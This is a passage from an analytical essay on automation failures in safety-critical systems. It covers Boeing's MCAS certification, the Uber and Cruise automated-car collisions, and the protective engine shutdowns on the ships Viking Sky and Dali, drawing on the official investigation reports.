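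Boeing told the NTSB that it had tested how pilots responded when MCAS moved the stabiliser, regardless of the cause. Such tests are a reasonable way to find out whether the column is strong enough to overcome the stabiliser, but a poor way to test whether pilots will recognise the problem, because recognition depends on what else is happening in the cockpit. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure, on the MAX and on other airliners whose assessments assume a prompt and correct pilot response.

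Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would trim out each movement before the next. But if pilots correct slightly too little each time, the errors add up, as they did after the handover on flight 610.

The larger movement limit of 2016 did not change the classification either. Boeing reasoned that high speed was still the worst case and that the limit there had barely changed. KNKT's report gives inconsistent accounts of the evidence for low speed. According to one passage, pilots tested the full low-speed movement in the simulator and rated it "minor". According to another, Boeing never simulated that 2.5-degree movement.

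A "major" rating allowed up to one failure in 100,000 flight hours, which a single vane could meet. A "hazardous" rating would have allowed only one in 10 million, and KNKT argues that a single vane would then have been unacceptable. Its estimate of one failure in a million hours is weak because it rests on a single failure in the young MAX fleet. Boeing's records for the whole 737 fleet show 25 stick-shaker activations around take-off, mostly from faulty vanes, in more than 240 million flight hours. That rate is close to one in 10 million, so it is doubtful whether a single vane would have failed the stricter test.

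The rating had a more certain effect on how closely Boeing examined the design. Only "hazardous" and "catastrophic" ratings required engineers to trace each component's possible failures through the system. Tracing the failure of one vane this way should have brought the stall warning, the false speeds and MCAS together in one analysis.

Nobody at the FAA connected them either. The agency commissioned a panel of international regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR). Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete, integrated function. According to AIN (2019), the panel also thought the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it. KNKT found that Boeing had told the FAA's flight-test staff about the larger movements but had not updated the stabiliser's safety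 assessment, so the agency's flight-control specialists may not have known.

### Avoiding simulator training

Boeing also wanted, for commercial reasons, the MAX to fly so much like the previous 737 that pilots could switch without simulator training. KNKT gives this as one reason for adding MCAS. In March 2016, Boeing decided to enlarge MCAS's movements. In discussions that began that month, it proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual and the list of differences between the two models, and the FAA agreed.

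Boeing argued that MCAS worked in the background without crew input, that pilots were not expected to encounter it in normal flying, and that existing procedures already covered a malfunction. A US regulation does bar manuals from including material that is unrelated to airworthiness or outside the crew's control. But Boeing's argument depended on the hazard assessment. A function that can repeatedly push the nose down because of a false reading is related to airworthiness, and pilots can do without a description of it only if they will recognise a malfunction anyway.

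Better information seems to have helped the Ethiopian crew cut power to the motor sooner. The NTSB points out that Boeing had sent details of MCAS to every MAX operator four months before that accident. The Ethiopian crew cut power after two activations, whereas the crew of flight 043, who had not been told about MCAS, did so after 12. The Ethiopian crew still lost the aircraft, so knowing about MCAS did not guarantee a recovery once the stabiliser was far out of position. The comparison is only suggestive because it involves just two crews.

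Boeing had also intended every MAX to display a message when the two vanes disagreed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. A separate error in the supplier's software limited the message to aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. About a fifth of airlines had bought that display, but Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled a correction for 2020.

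The majority staff of the US House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee gave commercial pressure more weight. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), criticized production pressures and the assumptions about pilots' reaction times, according to Business Jet Traveler. It also faulted the FAA's oversight.

Part of the FAA's explanation is that it did not emphasise MCAS because Boeing had presented it as a change to an existing function, the speed trim system, and said it would act only in limited conditions. The transport department's inspector general also found that Boeing did not send the formal risk assessments until more than four years into a five-year certification. FAA managers replied that such timing "isn't unusual", according to AIN (2020).

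### The redesign

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after a 20-month grounding. In its statement on the Lion Air report, Boeing had described three changes to MCAS, each addressing a different part of the conflict.

MCAS now acts only if both vanes agree, so one faulty vane can no longer start a nose-down movement or suspend the column cutout. But the aircraft loses MCAS whenever the vanes disagree, and the column may then feel too light if the pilot approaches a stall. This reverses the old priority when the evidence is doubtful. The change seems clearly right, because a real approach to a stall during a vane failure should be far rarer than the failure itself. The comparison does not protect against both vanes being wrong in the same way.

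MCAS also now activates only once in response to a false reading, which removes the conflict between the pilots' trim switches and the automatic reset. If a pilot trims back too little, MCAS does not activate again and add to the error.

The last change to MCAS limits its total movement so that the pilot can always overcome it with the column. In the terms used for the factory pump, Boeing added a constraint to the priority rule. MCAS still has to move the stabiliser nose-down while the pilot is pulling back, because that is how it makes the column heavier near a stall.

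Other changes address the assumption about pilots. Boeing promised to make the vane-disagreement message work on every MAX. The FAA required new procedures for unwanted stabiliser movement, and The Washington Times (2020) reported that pilots would need new simulator training before flying the aircraft. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* lists a vane test and a check flight for each aircraft before its return to service. It also lists new routing for the stabiliser's wiring, which made the MAX comply with wire-separation rules.

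## Two automated cars: braking held back in 2018 and a pull-over after a collision in 2023

MCAS acted immediately on a false reading. To guard against that kind of error, Uber's engineers programmed their automated test cars to wait one second before braking hard. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, one of those cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its software had detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then waited one second.

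Five years later, in San Francisco, a driverless taxi ran into a pedestrian and stopped. It then drove forward with her underneath, because its software was programmed to move it out of the traffic lane. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM).

### Six seconds in Tempe

Uber had added its own driving software and sensors to the test car, a Volvo XC90. The sensors included a lidar (which measures distance with laser light), eight radars and eleven cameras. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. At 9:58 p.m. the car was doing about 44 mph (71 km/h) in the right-hand lane of a dry, lit road. The woman was crossing from the left where there was no crosswalk.

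The first three columns below come from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The last is an estimate of the constant deceleration the car would have needed from that moment to stop before reaching her, calculated as *v*²/2*d*, where *v* is the car's speed and *d* its distance from her.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path | Braking needed (m/s²) |
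|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | 2 |
| 5.2 | other | stationary | 2 |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | 2.5 |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | 2.5 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the two | 3 to 4 |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | 4 |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | 4 |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | 7 |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | 8.5 |
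| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | impossible |

Braking at 3 or 4 m/s² is firm but ordinary. Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s², and the Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. Until a little over two seconds before impact, the car could have stopped within Uber's limits. Driving smoothly and avoiding the woman were therefore compatible for most of the approach, and they conflicted only because the software recognised the danger so late.

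### Why the predicted path kept resetting

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, called its tracking history, and from a goal that depended on its classification. A vehicle's goal was normally to continue along its lane. An object classified as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the software might have predicted that she would cross if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian and measuring her speed.

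The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her tracking history and treated her as a new object. She walked across the road for more than five seconds, but the prediction software received a series of new objects that were either standing still or moving along the neighbouring lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system detected an object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it to the right. By 1.2 seconds, she had moved too far across for that plan to work.

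The software could have detected the danger from her successive positions, which would have shown something moving sideways towards the car's lane, whether it was classified as a person, a bicycle or an unknown object. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes.

Uber also had good reason to expect someone to cross there. Its fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they met people crossing away from crosswalks. Operator training included practice with motorised dummies representing such pedestrians. The company had anticipated the hazard when it trained its operators, but had not programmed its software to assign pedestrians outside crosswalks the goal of crossing the road.

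### The one-second wait

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The rate of increase is called jerk, and passengers feel high jerk as a sudden lurch. In an emergency, the software held back its braking for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over.

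If the danger remained after that second, the software calculated whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked up to those limits. If not, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

Together, these rules allowed hard braking in few situations. A situation counted as an emergency only if braking within the limits could not prevent a collision, and after the one-second wait the car would usually be closer to the obstacle. The software would therefore brake hard only if the situation had improved during the wait, for instance because the obstacle had moved.

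Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the wait because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. This worry was reasonable, since other vehicles ran into the back of Uber's self-driving test cars in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents recorded between September 2016 and March 2018. Sudden braking may not have caused any of these collisions, but they show that another vehicle was often close behind.

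Waiting before braking reduced frequent small risks but increased a rare large one. Suppose, for illustration, that 99 of every 100 emergencies the software detected were false. Braking hard every time would mean 99 unnecessary hard stops for each one that was needed. Waiting a second might avoid most of those 99, but in the one real emergency a car at 43 mph would travel another 19 metres before braking. The software could have reduced this risk by braking moderately while it checked. At 3 m/s², a false alarm would have slowed the car by less than 7 mph in that second.

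Removing the wait alone would probably not have changed the outcome in Tempe. When the wait began, the car already needed to brake at about 8.5 m/s² to stop in time. That was above the limit, so the software would have gone straight to its alarm and gradual slowdown. The rule against braking only to reduce the severity of a collision mattered more. In a weighted sum, that rule would give a 20 mph collision the same penalty as a 40 mph one.

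The jerk limit would also have weakened any braking. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. If it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, as hard as Uber's limits allowed, it would still have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph, because the braking would have taken more than a second to build up. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. These estimates ignore any lag in the brakes themselves.

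The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be technically reasonable in an experimental system, where errors are expected. It criticised combining that suppression with a design that did not brake for an unavoidable crash, because this removed another layer of protection.

### The braking system Volvo had fitted

The Volvo's factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians and cyclists. They worked when a person was driving, but switched off whenever Uber's software took control. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives two reasons. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for whether Volvo's or Uber's braking commands took priority.

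The companies had therefore noticed a possible conflict between two braking functions and avoided it by turning one off. That is reasonable if the remaining function can do everything the other did. Uber's software could not, because it braked less hard and would not brake to reduce the severity of a crash.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path and walking speed. Its automatic braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. It avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 cases, because slowing the car gave her time to get out of the way. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, reproduced the crash on a closed course with the same model of car, which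 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with Volvo's warning and emergency braking switched on. Two obstacles had kept Uber's and Volvo's systems from running together, and both were resolved within nine months. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for which system has priority over the brakes in different circumstances.

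### The operator as the last safeguard

Uber relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies, so she had to take over in the situations its software handled worst. The software did not alert her when the one-second wait began, and its alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

She was not watching the road. A video was streaming on her phone throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up with about one second left. She turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

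The safeguard was still weak. People are poor at monitoring automation for failures, and research cited by the NTSB found that they get worse as failures become rarer. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. An automated system that fails less often could therefore make its human backup less reliable, unless something else keeps the operator attentive.

Uber had evidence of this problem before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it reviewed in-car videos and identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. It checked the videos infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. In autumn 2017 it also reduced the crew from two people to one, so nobody else was watching the road and the driver also had to record events on a tablet.

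The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively and doing too little to prevent their complacency, all because of an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

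The braking rules appear among the NTSB's findings but not in its statement of probable cause. As at Warsaw, the official cause begins with the person at the controls. The evidence supports the finding about the operator, but another operator may also look away, and under the same braking rules nobody would then stop the car.

Uber reduced the one-second wait in stages, testing the effect of each reduction, and eventually removed it. It also allowed emergency braking when this could lessen a crash but not prevent it, raised the jerk limit, and had the software consider that a pedestrian might be crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, which gives little evidence of how often the new software would brake unnecessarily at 45 mph. In Uber's own simulation of the crash with the revised software,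 the car braked more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

### A pedestrian under a driverless taxi

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan struck a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise taxi, and the Nissan's driver fled. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the collision, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed how Cruise dealt with regulators afterwards. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission.

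The taxi was travelling at about 18 mph. The woman landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her, and the taxi began to brake 0.25 seconds before contact. According to Exponent, the taxi could have avoided her only if it had started braking as soon as she landed, and a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Exponent allows two to three seconds for a driver to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. By that measure, Uber's one-second wait was too short for an operator who noticed the danger only when the software did.

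Exponent identified a weakness in what the taxi's software did before the impact. The software predicted the paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian and checked whether either would cross the taxi's path. It did not check whether they might hit each other, although such a collision could put either one in front of the taxi.

The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman. Until then, it had performed about as well as Exponent would have expected of a human driver. It then moved forward again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph.

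### Why the car moved again

A car that stops in a traffic lane after a collision may be hit from behind, and it blocks other traffic, including ambulances. Moving to the roadside is therefore a common-sense fallback. Cruise explains in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) that, after a collision, its software chose a response meant to minimise safety risks "and other disruption". The choice depended on who else was involved, which part of the car had been hit and how severe the impact seemed. The car would pull out of traffic in many cases and stay where it was in others.

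In the 2023 collision, the software mistook a frontal collision for a side collision, partly because its estimate of the woman's position was wrong. Cruise reported that the same error could happen with any pedestrian lying low on the ground in the car's path. Because the software had identified a side collision, it chose an "outermost lane stop", which moves the car to the lane at the edge of the road, instead of an emergency stop.

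Even under that rule, the taxi should have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But Cruise's digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not register the taxi as being in an acceptable place to stop. Exponent identifies the software's misclassification of the crash as a side collision as the root cause of the movement, and the map error as a contributing factor.

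The woman's legs were visible in a side camera the whole time she was under the taxi. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. A function intended for mechanical problems eventually stopped the taxi. The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and this triggered a degraded state, in which the software orders an immediate stop. The taxi came to rest 8.8 seconds after it first hit her.

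Exponent found that the software's changing classification of the woman did not affect its response after the collision, because the software treated all objects other than vehicles the same way. By contrast, each time the software reclassified the woman in the Tempe crash, it erased the evidence that she was moving.

A human driver would have made a better decision with less information. In Exponent's judgement, an alert driver would have known that there had been some sort of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The driver would not need to know which side of the car was hit. Stopping to look does little harm if nobody is there, but moving can be disastrous if somebody is underneath. If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should move only when the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 1,000. The required certainty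 should be higher still if the car has just hit a person.

Staying put is sometimes wrong, since a car might stop on a railway crossing or catch fire. A separate rule should handle those cases, based on evidence of the danger. The possibility of such a danger is a poor reason to move after an impact that the software has not correctly identified.

### A failure too rare to find by driving

Cruise recalled the software in November 2023, having already stopped its driverless service on 26 October. The recall covered 950 systems, all owned by Cruise or GM, and updated the part of the software that detects collisions and selects the response. Cruise stated that with this update the taxi would have remained stationary on 2 October. The recall corrected what Exponent had called the root cause, but the filing describes no change to the map and does not mention the contributing factor.

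Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated from past driving data and simulations that the defect could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The wide range suggests a rough estimate, but even the higher rate explains why road testing had not revealed the problem. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles in total, so by this estimate the expected number of such collisions was between 0.05 and 0.5.

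At the same rate, a larger service of 950 taxis, each driving 30,000 miles a year (an assumed figure), could be expected to have one such collision between every four months and every three and a half years. If engineers rely on road driving to find a conflict of this kind, someone has to be hurt before they find it. An engineer could have tested for it in simulation by placing a pedestrian on the ground in front of the car and checking what the car did after the impact.

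The explanation of the taxi's behaviour depends heavily on information from Cruise. The company supplied the recall filing, and Exponent based much of its analysis on the company's records. Cruise also removed parts of that analysis before publication to protect business information, which limits how far outsiders can check the collision software. The timing and distance are more reliable because they come from video and vehicle sensors. Quinn Emanuel's review covered Cruise's dealings with regulators and explicitly did not assess the safety of its cars. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report documents Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's.

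That review does show how the most important fact about the collision, that the taxi had dragged the woman, nearly went unnoticed outside Cruise. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the morning of 3 October. At meetings that day with federal and state regulators, Cruise staff played or tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise had set out to mislead the regulators, although it had not interviewed them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which complained that it had learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. An investigator who did not know about the dragging would see a collision that a human driver caused and the taxi could hardly have avoided, and would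 have little reason to examine the pull-over rule.

### Braking and pulling over under uncertainty

Uber said the one-second wait in the Tempe crash was meant to prevent extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. Such manoeuvres can endanger the people in the car and those behind it. The wait was therefore not simply a case of putting comfort ahead of safety, although Uber's software also aimed for smooth driving, and limiting jerk makes a ride more comfortable. In San Francisco, clearing the lane was also a safety objective, though Cruise wanted to limit disruption to traffic as well. By pulling over, the car failed to meet the more urgent objective of not injuring a person it had already hit.

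Both cars also acted on a classification without allowing for the consequences if it was wrong. Better sensors and software would reduce such mistakes but not eliminate them. The designer can also choose an action that is acceptable under every plausible classification. With that approach, the Uber car would have slowed moderately for anything moving into its lane, and the Cruise car would have stayed still after hitting a person, wherever the impact seemed to be.

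This approach also has a drawback, because a car that slows for every uncertain object will sometimes slow for nothing. NHTSA, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, had investigated whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, after two reported crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Cruise then had a problem with unnecessary braking. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), dated 9 August, covers 1,194 vehicles running software from before the company resumed supervised driving that May. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* describes cars that braked unexpectedly, sometimes because they wrongly detected a risk ahead, and could be hit by a vehicle following closely. Uber had tried to prevent the same danger with its one-second wait.

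## Viking Sky and Dali: engines that shut down to protect themselves

A car that has lost track of its surroundings can usually stop and stay where it is, but a ship whose engine has stopped keeps moving with its momentum, the wind and the current, and its crew can hardly steer it. Large marine engines still shut down automatically when oil or cooling-water pressure is low, because continuing to run could wreck them.

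On 23 March 2019, such shutdowns stopped every working generator on the cruise ship Viking Sky during a storm off Norway. With 1,374 people on board, the ship drifted to within about its own length of running aground. On 26 March 2024, another protective shutdown stopped the main engine of the container ship Dali in Baltimore harbour. Four minutes later the ship hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. Much of the bridge collapsed, and six road workers died.

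### What the shutdown protects

In a running diesel engine, pumps force oil into the bearings that support the crankshaft, so the shaft turns on a thin film of oil without touching the metal around it. If the oil pressure fails, the film breaks down and the shaft rubs against the bearings, which can quickly overheat and seize. A hot bearing can also ignite the oil mist inside the engine.

Loss of cooling water is usually less urgent. The water carries heat away from the cylinders, and when it stops flowing, the metal and remaining water keep absorbing heat for a while. Eventually the cylinders can crack or the pistons can jam. An engine running slowly produces less heat, so it lasts longer.

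According to NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), the Dali's crew could not override an engine shutdown for low oil pressure or excessive speed, but they could cancel one for low cooling-water pressure.

Classification societies, non-governmental organisations that set technical standards for ships and inspect them, write many of the rules for such shutdowns. A ship's owner chooses which society to use. The Japanese society ClassNK, which classed the Dali at the time of the accident, allows a shutdown where continuing to run the engine could lead to "complete breakdown, serious damage or explosion". It lets the engine's manufacturer judge whether a loss of cooling water poses that risk.

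The effect of an engine shutdown depends on how the ship is driven. On Viking Sky, diesel generators supplied electricity to the motors that turned the propellers, so without them the ship had no propulsion. The Dali had one large diesel engine connected directly to one propeller, and separate generators for its electricity. Stopping that engine also weakened the steering, because a rudder works by deflecting water and the propeller normally drives a strong flow over it.

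### Viking Sky: 39 minutes without useful propulsion

Viking Sky left Tromsø on 21 March 2019 with one of its four generators out of service because a turbocharger had failed five days earlier. The other three could supply 16,800 of the ship's 23,520 kilowatts. Two days later the ship was crossing Hustadvika, an exposed stretch of coast with many shoals. As forecast, the winds were gale to storm force and the waves were 9 to 10 metres high.

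Each generator drew its oil from a sump tank. Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Interim Report 12 November 2019* (2019) found that the crew kept these tanks 28 to 40 per cent full, but the engine manufacturer, MAN, recommended 68 to 75 per cent. As the ship pitched and rolled, the oil moved away from the suction pipes. The pumps then drew in air, and the oil pressure fell.

Between 5:00 and 9:04 that morning, the generators had registered 18 alarms for low oil level or volume, each of which cleared within a few seconds of being accepted. At 13:37, low oil pressure caused generator 4 to reduce its load. It shut down eight minutes later, and generator 2 stopped eight seconds after that. This left only generator 1, which could supply about a fifth of the ship's full power. The engineers restarted generator 2 after about 11 minutes, but at 13:58 both it and generator 1 shut down.

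An emergency generator started within 30 seconds, but it supplied only the emergency switchboard. The captain sent a mayday and had both anchors dropped, but they did not hold. The ship drifted towards the shore at 6 to 7 knots, fast enough to cover its 228-metre length in just over a minute.

The engineers transferred 10.8 cubic metres of oil into the three tanks, restarted generator 2 and had power on the main switchboard at 14:22. They restarted the first propulsion motor at 14:29. In all, it took 39 minutes to get both motors working with enough power to move ahead at 1 to 5 knots. Helicopters began lifting passengers off that afternoon and continued until the next morning, by which time 479 people were ashore. Eighteen passengers were injured.

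### What the Norwegian investigators concluded

The same agency, by then renamed the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority (NSIA), published its final findings in March 2024. *Report on loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* attributes the accident to too little oil in the tanks of all the operating generators, combined with the ship's motion.

According to the main findings reproduced in IIMS's *NSIA report into Viking Sky investigation published*, protection systems shut down the three generators in response to low oil pressure. None of NSIA's 14 recommendations involves changing the shutdown setting or adding an override. That is reasonable, because the sensors correctly detected that the engines were losing their oil supply, and the shutdown left the engines able to run again once the engineers had refilled the tanks.

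The investigators looked instead at why the pumps had drawn in air. They found that the shipyard, Fincantieri, had designed tanks that did not comply with the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which requires machinery to keep working while a ship rolls and pitches to stated angles. The ship's motion at the first shutdown was well within those angles. Lloyd's Register, the classification society, had not independently checked that the tanks complied.

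Nobody had told the crew the right oil level either. In 2016, engineers on a sister ship asked MAN what level it recommended, but MAN could not give a clear answer because the shipyard had designed the tanks. The management company knew of this exchange but issued no guidance until after the accident. The remote gauges were also unreliable, and one generator's readings contained a significant error. The heavy-weather checklist included adjusting the oil levels, and the log recorded it as complete, but nobody had added oil since Tromsø.

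NSIA also thought insufficient training had probably slowed the recovery. The crew had practised for blackouts, but never for a full blackout without a standby generator. They had to carry out a specific sequence of actions on a complex control system while the ship drifted toward shore.

### The Norwegian Maritime Authority's objections

The Norwegian Maritime Authority, the government agency that regulates Norwegian ships, agrees that low oil caused the blackout but insists that the tanks complied with SOLAS. It points out that the ships have had no further loss of oil pressure since their crews began keeping more oil in the tanks. It also says it would have detained Viking Sky and other ships with similar tanks if it had doubted the design.

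A few years without another blackout is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the problem is solved, because ships seldom meet such weather and operators may now avoid it. NSIA also doubts that the higher oil levels solve it, since nobody has documented that these levels make the tanks compliant or calculated how much motion the ships can now withstand.

Part of the disagreement arises because SOLAS specifies how far a ship may roll and pitch, but not how quickly or for how long, and these affect how oil moves in a tank. Two competent engineers could therefore test the same tank differently and reach opposite conclusions. NSIA recommended an international guideline to settle this. The disagreement also affects who has to act. If the crew simply kept too little oil, the operator can correct the problem, but if the tanks break the rules, the shipyard, Lloyd's Register and the Authority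 have to act as well.

The two agencies also disagree about the missing generator. NSIA says the ship should not have left Tromsø, because without its fourth generator it lacked the redundancy required by rules meant to let a passenger ship return to port after an emergency such as a fire. The Norwegian Maritime Authority replies that those rules were not the issue, since the fourth generator's tank was also low and a blackout would probably have happened anyway. The interim report supports that point, because it found low levels in all the tanks, so the same storm and filling practice could have stopped the fourth generator too.

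*Supply of lubrication oil in heavy weather*, a notice the Norwegian Maritime Authority issued days after the accident, stated that the level alarms had not sounded before the ship entered Hustadvika. The later interim report, however, recorded 18 alarms that morning, which suggests that the engineers had several hours to add oil.

One rule has changed. The Norwegian Maritime Authority reports that the International Association of Classification Societies, whose members class over 90 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage, has revised its requirement M46. M46 covers how machinery must cope with a ship's motion, so the revision deals with keeping oil available, not with what an engine should do when its oil pressure falls.

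### Dali: from a loose wire to a stopped engine

The Dali was 300 metres long and displaced about 112,000 tonnes when it left Baltimore for Sri Lanka. Its generators fed a high-voltage switchboard, which supplied a low-voltage switchboard through a transformer. The main engine's oil pumps ran on high voltage, while its cooling-water and fuel pumps, the steering pumps and most of the lighting ran on low voltage.

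The accident began with a label that the shipyard fitted badly when it built the switchboard. The label's plastic sleeve covered the collar at the end of a signal wire and kept the wire from going fully into its terminal. The wire powered a device designed to hold a circuit breaker closed and to open it if the device's own voltage fell too low. At 1:25 a.m. the wire lost contact, the breaker opened, and the transformer lost its supply. The monitoring system gave no warning because the breaker had behaved as it would if an operator had switched it off.

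| Time after first blackout (min:s) | Event | Distance to bridge (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Low-voltage power fails; cooling and steering pumps stop | 975 |
| 0:08 | Main engine shuts down | – |
| 0:58 | Electrician restores low voltage; two steering pumps restart | 740 |
| 1:10 | Emergency generator connects; third steering pump restarts | – |
| 2:04 | Second blackout: high and low voltage fail | 460 |
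| 2:07 | Standby generator restores high voltage | – |
| 2:36 | Electrician restores low voltage again | – |
| 3:42 | Crew confirms release of the anchor | – |
| 4:09 | Ship hits the pier at 6.4 knots | 0 |

The main engine still had oil pressure after the first blackout, because high-voltage power was still on. The engine stopped because its cooling pumps had no electricity. By the time the electrician restored steering power, the ship was already turning to the right, towards a pier only 60 metres outside the channel. The crew could now move the rudder, but with the propeller stopped it had little effect.

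Another protective function delayed the Dali's emergency generator. An interlock, meant to keep the generator from running without cooling air, prevented it from starting until a switch confirmed that the radiator's air damper was open. International rules require emergency power within 45 seconds, but it took 70. The NTSB thinks the switch probably did not register the damper as open in time, but could not establish why. The delay did limited harm because the electrician had restored low-voltage power 12 seconds before the emergency generator connected.

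### Six seconds to cancel

The crew could have kept the main engine running by pressing a button within six seconds of the shutdown alarm. The engine would then have slowed to 40 per cent of its maximum speed, roughly the speed at which it was already turning. But the button worked only at the station controlling the engine, which was on the bridge. The people there had just lost most of their lighting and were hearing many alarms at once. The NTSB considered it unrealistic to expect them to cancel the shutdown in time. Boeing had similarly expected pilots to react to MCAS within three seconds.

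HD Hyundai Heavy Industries (HHI), which built both the ship and the engine, told investigators that the delay was meant to allow for false alarms and sensor errors. It was also meant to give the crew time to check whether the emergency was real and respond, for example by starting a standby system. That makes sense if one pump fails, but in a low-voltage blackout a standby cooling pump would have no power either.

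The ship's restart times show how unsuitable the setting was for a blackout. The breakers had an automatic mode that could restore low-voltage power through a second transformer in about 10 seconds. The cooling pumps would then wait another 45 seconds, because the ship's machinery restarted in a staggered sequence. Even in the best case, cooling water would return after about 55 seconds, but the engine would shut down after about eight. Any low-voltage blackout would therefore stop the main engine unless somebody pressed the button. An engineer could have found this conflict by comparing three numbers in the ship's documents, without anticipating a loose wire.

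On the night of the accident, the breakers were in manual mode. No rule or company procedure specified which mode to use. Automatic mode would have cut the first blackout from 58 seconds to 10, but the main engine would still have stopped.

### The flushing pump and the second blackout

The second blackout had a separate cause. The two generators running that night were getting their fuel from a flushing pump, which was meant for clearing old fuel out of the pipes during maintenance. Unlike the regular fuel pumps, it had no backup and did not restart automatically after a power cut, so somebody had to go down two decks to restart it by hand.

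The pump supplying the generators with fuel stopped in the first blackout, with all the other low-voltage equipment. The generators ran on the fuel left in their pipes for about two minutes, then began to slow down. The power management system disconnected them because they were no longer producing electricity at the right frequency, and the ship lost power again. Three seconds later, a standby generator whose own fuel pumps had restarted took over.

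The crew had used the flushing pump for at least seven months. They believed the regular pumps and pipes contained fuel that emissions rules prohibited in some waters, and perhaps bacterial growth that could contaminate the rest of the system. The previous chief engineer estimated that cleaning the pumps and pipes would take a few days, which he did not have. So the crew gave up automatic recovery from a blackout to keep suspect fuel out of the engines, which did no visible harm as long as the power stayed on.

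The crew had seen what could go wrong the day before the accident. While the ship was in port, a crew member closed an exhaust damper by mistake, which stalled the only generator in use and blacked out the ship. Another generator took over, but nobody had restarted the flushing pump that supplied its fuel, and the generator failed about five minutes later. While restoring power, the electrician also switched to the other transformer, whose breaker had the loose wire. The ship sailed that night with that transformer still connected and the flushing pump still in use.

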